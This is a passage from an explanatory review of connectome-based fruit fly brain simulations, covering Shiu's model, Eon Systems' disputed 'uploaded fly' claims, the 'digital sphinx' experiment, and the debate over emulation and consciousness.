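Asis could not test learning from reward, because sugar input activated none of the model's 307 PAM neurons, the dopamine neurons that signal reward. Christie and colleagues had used the model to trace the route from sugar input to the PAM neurons through the fox neurons. However, they raised the weight per synapse from 0.275 mV to between 0.37 and 0.39 mV, an increase of 35 to 42%, which is outside the range that Shiu's team had checked. They also drove taste interneurons along with the sugar receptors.

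Asis repeated the simulation at those weights. At most 17 PAM neurons responded, compared with roughly 200 in the original study, and silencing fox did not reduce the number. The few responses seemed to come from bursts of activity across the whole brain. A setting that the original study did not report may explain the difference, so the repeat does not prove that the first simulation was wrong, but the original result is too uncertain to rely on for now.

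Experiments by Christie and colleagues provide better support for the route itself. Fox excited the PAM neurons in dissected brains, and blocking fox or CB0233 impaired learning in living flies. The result for CB0233 is only modest evidence for the simulation, because that one cell type receives 41% of the synapses that fox makes onto the candidate relay neurons. Anyone counting synapses would probably have tested it first.

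### Fitting the unknown values

Modellers can have a computer search for neuron properties that make the network do something useful, instead of giving every neuron the same properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for the circuits that detect motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome fixes which neurons connect to which, and the relative strength of connections between the same two types. Training determined the remaining 734 numbers: a response speed and resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

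They trained 50 copies to estimate motion in video clips, without recordings from flies, and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and that the cell types T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues made two comparisons that are relevant to the Shiu model. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the 734 parameters got the light and dark preferences right, but predicted direction poorly. Training did no better when all excitatory cells shared one set of properties and all inhibitory cells another. This is close to the assumption in the Shiu model, where every neuron is identical. Detecting motion requires comparing signals that arrive at different times, so it is not surprising that cells need different speeds. Feeding predictions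 mostly concern whether a signal gets through, and identical neurons may be good enough for that.

Minnick and colleagues point out that once training has adjusted the parameters, nobody can tell how much the wiring explains by itself. Training also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. The 50 trained networks had the same wiring and the same task, yet they fell into three groups in their predictions for one subtype of T4 cell. In one group the cell preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The correct group performed best on the task, but by less than 1% on average.

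The same wiring diagram can produce different behaviour depending on how strong the synapses are. For example, if two neurons inhibit each other and receive the same steady input, both keep firing when the synapses are weak, but one can silence the other when they are strong. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, argue that spiking network models remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections. The Shiu model avoids the ambiguity by assuming the same parameter values throughout the brain. This determines how the model behaves, but does not show that the fly's brain behaves the same way.

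Recordings of real neurons can narrow the choice. According to theoretical work summarised in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, activity from a small subset of neurons can be enough. For example, choosing the vision networks with the correct T4 response also selected the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4. Computing power is not the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues' version runs far faster on 12 Loihi 2 chips than in conventional software, and Ye's needs only a single FPGA, a type of reprogrammable chip.

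## Simulated bodies and the dispute over emulation

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released videos of the brain model controlling a simulated fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Michael Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The posts drew millions of views, and neuroscientists quickly objected to the word "uploaded".

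### How the virtual fly works

Two days after Andregg's announcement, the company explained its method in a technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
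3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as "turn left".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses next.

The body is NeuroMechFly, which Minnick and colleagues also used. Other researchers built it from an X-ray scan of a real fly and gave it 87 joints. Eon's team chose the output neurons by hand:

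| Behaviour | Neurons that control it |
|---|---|
| Walking forwards | oDN1 |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Grooming the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 |
| Feeding | MN9 |

Eon Systems compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's movement without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little the brain model has to do. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which often work in groups. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2026) points out that about 15,000 neurons in the fly's nerve cord turn their commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of these nerve cord neurons. Its choice of oDN1 for walking speed is also debatable, because silencing that neuron did not slow walking flies in the halting experiments by Sapkal and colleagues.

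Eon's team also had to decide how strongly each stimulus should activate its sensory neurons, and how sharply the fly should turn at a given firing rate. They describe these settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". The settings matter because firing rates have to be converted into an actual walking speed, and the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right.

For vision, Eon used the trained network by Lappalainen and colleagues and fed its activity into the brain model. This activity is prominent in the video, but the company calls it "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that detect looming objects excite escape neurons, but Eon has not connected the escape neurons to the body.

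It is also unclear what makes the fly start walking. Eon did not release the code that joins the brain to the body, so an amateur programmer spent about three days rebuilding part of the system and described the attempt in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* (2026). The programmer found that P9, a neuron that drives forward walking, seemed to be firing in an early version of Eon's brain code because the code forced it to. If the fly in the video worked the same way, Eon's programmers switched the walking on, and the brain model could only steer or interrupt it. Eon's post does not mention P9, so this is unconfirmed.

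### The "91% behavior accuracy"

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy" and credited this to the connections, their weights, the map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equations. All four are parts of the brain model, which also scored 91% in 2024, so the figure almost certainly comes from that score.

If the 91% figure is the 2024 model's score, it does not measure the virtual fly's accuracy, because that model had no body and none of the 164 predictions behind its score concerned walking or steering. In its technical post, Eon Systems gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly and does not compare its movements with those of real flies. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon had still not explained the 91% and should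 have tested the fly's behaviour against real data, using clearly defined measures.

*Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* (Wright, 2026) contains a second figure that has caused confusion, Eon's claim that the simulated neurons match the firing of those in a real fly brain with 95% accuracy. Nobody could have measured this, because no one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously in any species, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The 95% probably comes from the 2024 screen of 106 cell types, which tested whether flies lifted part of the proboscis.

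### A body that already knows how to walk

NeuroMechFly's controllers can walk without any brain model. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that this is the main problem with the video as evidence. A short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward could replace the connectome, and the result would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's creators had already published a video of their virtual fly doing something very similar without a connectome.

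The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, goes further in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argues that the body model can turn badly timed signals into a normal-looking step, so even a random number generator could appear to behave like a fly. The foundation also objects to the virtual world, where the fly meets dust, then a trail to food, then food. If only one action makes sense at each moment, a viewer can't tell whether the brain model is choosing between actions.

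This is right about the legs but slightly overstated about the choice of behaviour. Random signals would make the fly walk, but they would also make it groom when there is no dust and try to feed when there is no food. In Eon's fly, activity has to travel from the antennae to the grooming neurons, or from the taste receptors to MN9, along routes that the real wiring provides. However, Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in 2024 with better evidence, so the video adds almost nothing to the case for the brain model.

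The amateur's attempt at grooming shows how much depends on the simulated body. The programmer stimulated the antennal neurons but had no ready-made grooming controller, so he or she had to calculate the positions of the front legs. The resulting fly flailed wildly.

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that a simulated fly body can walk with a simulated worm brain attached. They had started the project in December but rushed to finish it in response to Eon. Eon had proposed a collaboration to Brunton and Tuthill a year earlier, but it never happened.

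The brain in their model is the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. Its connections stay fixed. Artificial neural networks translate the fly body's sensations into input for the worm neurons, and the worm neurons' output into leg movements. The team trained these networks with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many variations and strengthens whatever earns a higher reward. The reward was for moving the legs as a real fly does, and after training the simulated fly walked.

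The researchers argue that a random network could have replaced the worm brain, because all the learning took place in the networks around it. A random network produces varied activity, which a second network, if flexible enough, can learn to turn into steps. The experiment therefore shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain if a trained network sits between the brain and the legs.

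All three of eLife's reviewers agreed that the warning is important, but they wanted more evidence. The first asked the team to run the comparison with a random or shuffled network, because they had only asserted what would happen. The second and third pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm connectome might supply a useful rhythm that the trained network adapts for walking. In that case, the model would not be as meaningless as its makers say. The third reviewer also suspected that a worm brain would do worse at tasks such as visual navigation, and asked how anyone could have recognised the model as useless if it had contained a fly brain.

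How closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly depends on how Eon joined the brain to the body, and accounts of this differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026) reports that Eon, too, used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts. Eon Systems says it used slightly modified versions of existing walking controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, and chose their links to the brain by hand. Wright reports that Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company, denied that the fly was "a reinforcement learning policy".

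These accounts partly overlap, because programmers can use reinforcement learning to teach a controller to imitate, as Brunton's team did. The important difference is how the brain was linked to the body. If Eon chose the link by hand, there was no trained translator to make up for a faulty brain model, and the sphinx is only a loose analogy. The objection to ready-made walking controllers applies either way.

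### Testing the wiring separately

Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus and worked on the trained vision network, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Turaga said that without more details from Eon, nobody can tell whether its model is more accurate than a random network.

Researchers could answer the question by rewiring the connectome while keeping Eon's body, controllers and links the same. Minnick and colleagues ran this kind of control on their own virtual fly. It reached 95% of odour sources with the real wiring and 18% with rewired connectomes, so a ready-made body does not always hide the difference between a real connectome and a rewired one.

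Eon has not reported such a test. Its fly would probably stop eating if someone scrambled the connectome, because in 2024 shuffling the weights almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. That would show that the route from sugar to MN9 depends on the wiring, but not that the brain model can coordinate legs. In a system like the sphinx, experimenters would also have to retrain the translating networks for each scrambled connectome. Otherwise, the fly might fail only because those networks had been trained on the original.

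### Doom, Beat Saber and the male connectome

More virtual flies appeared in September 2026, when researchers published the connectome of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections that includes the ventral nerve cord. Modellers can therefore read the motor neurons directly instead of guessing how a few descending neurons would move the legs.

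Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games, including *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault welcomed the public interest but found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* acknowledged that it could play only the one track it had learned, because it hardly used what it saw. Other hobbyists trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the fly could play. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point", which is the problem that the digital sphinx illustrates.

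One of the more careful projects, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), simulates all 166,700 neurons with the parameters that Shiu and colleagues used. A webcam drives the fly's visual neurons, and its leg motor neurons set the speed of a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors then stimulate the neurons that sense balance and leg position. The project's description says that two of the gaming versions lack this feedback. But the machine's steps are produced mechanically, so here too the simulated neurons control only speed and direction.

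### Simulation, emulation and upload

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, and an emulation if it matches them because it implements the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

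They also rate models on several scales, each with four levels from pure simulation to full emulation. The 2024 model would score roughly as follows:

| Feature | The 2024 model | Level (4 is highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Proofread connectome, without gap junctions | Close to 4 |
| Neurons included | Nearly the whole brain, no nerve cord | 3 |
| Detail of each neuron | A single point with a threshold | 3 |
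| Timing | Fine enough for individual spikes | 3 |
| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory | 2 |
| Plasticity | None | 1 |
| Neuromodulation | None | 1 |

The model just meets their definition of "whole brain", which requires at least 90% of the neurons. Its 127,400 neurons are about 91.5% of the 139,255 in the finished map.

The Carboncopies Foundation defines emulation similarly but requires a brain emulation to reproduce the cognitive processes that matter for its purpose. It proposes checking whether a virtual fly has a working internal compass, whether its behaviour changes with its internal state, and whether it carries an individual's memories.

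The 2024 model has a mixed record on internal dynamics. It correctly predicted how certain neurons in the taste and grooming circuits respond, including some that nobody had tested before, so it did more than match outputs. But in the smell circuit, the same equations produced activity that continued after the odour had gone, and Eon reports no test of the compass. Aran Nayebi, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon's model lacks neurotransmitters and the strengths of the connections. This is slightly unfair, because the model includes estimates of both, although estimates are not as good as measurements.

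The model has no hunger or any other internal state, so it fails the test of state dependence outright. It also cannot form memories, as Andregg acknowledged in the announcement. It might contain traces of what the scanned fly had learned, if learning changed the number of synapses. Any memory stored only as a change in the strength of existing synapses would be lost, because the model gives every synapse the same strength.

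The virtual fly combines data from several sources rather than copying one individual. The brain's wiring comes from one female, the neuron parameters from other studies, the body from a different fly, and the visual network from a template trained on a task. To test whether a model behaves like a particular fly, researchers would need to record from that fly before scanning its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare.

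Andregg accepts many of these limits but stands by the claim. He told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept." In his view, uploads have different levels, and Eon's fly is a "minimum viable product". Both definitions of emulation partly support this view, since they allow for different levels of detail.

Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that calling something an "upload" claims more than calling it a "model" or "simulation". Just as an uploaded photo is the photo itself, an uploaded fly should be able to do whatever the original could, even in situations nobody planned for. If using a connectome is enough for a partial upload, the 2024 model was already one before Eon gave it a body, and so is any other model based on real wiring. This argument is stronger than Andregg's. The idea of levels may be reasonable, but the announcement didn't mention a level, and most people who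 read "We've uploaded a fruit fly" would have assumed it meant the whole animal.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a supporter of eventual mind uploading, was harsher. In a statement on X, Hayworth called the video misleading and accused Eon of claiming something fly neuroscience has yet to achieve in order to raise money. Hayworth expects a real fly upload to take years or decades, mainly because researchers still have to measure how each type of neuron and synapse behaves.

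Shiu has made more modest claims than Andregg. He told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. "Embodied model" fits what Eon built, but "digital twin" still suggests that the model matches a particular fly. Tuthill described his team's role as "calming the waters" in a field where a lot is happening, and Brunton urged caution in interpreting this kind of work.

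### Whether the virtual fly has experiences

Andregg first wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and wants to give it a rich environment. Andregg later told The Verge that the company and its academic collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious.

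Some critics reject inferring experience from any simulation, however detailed. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from the simulation of a conscious system is "a category error". Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, has compared it to thinking that a computer simulating a rainstorm must be wet inside. People who believe that the right computation is enough for consciousness would disagree, and no experiment on flies can settle the disagreement.

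But even they would have little reason to accept Andregg's argument about this fly. Activating taste neurons in a model shows only that the model processes a signal, not that it tastes anything. And Eon's own engineers say that the visual activity barely affects what the fly does.
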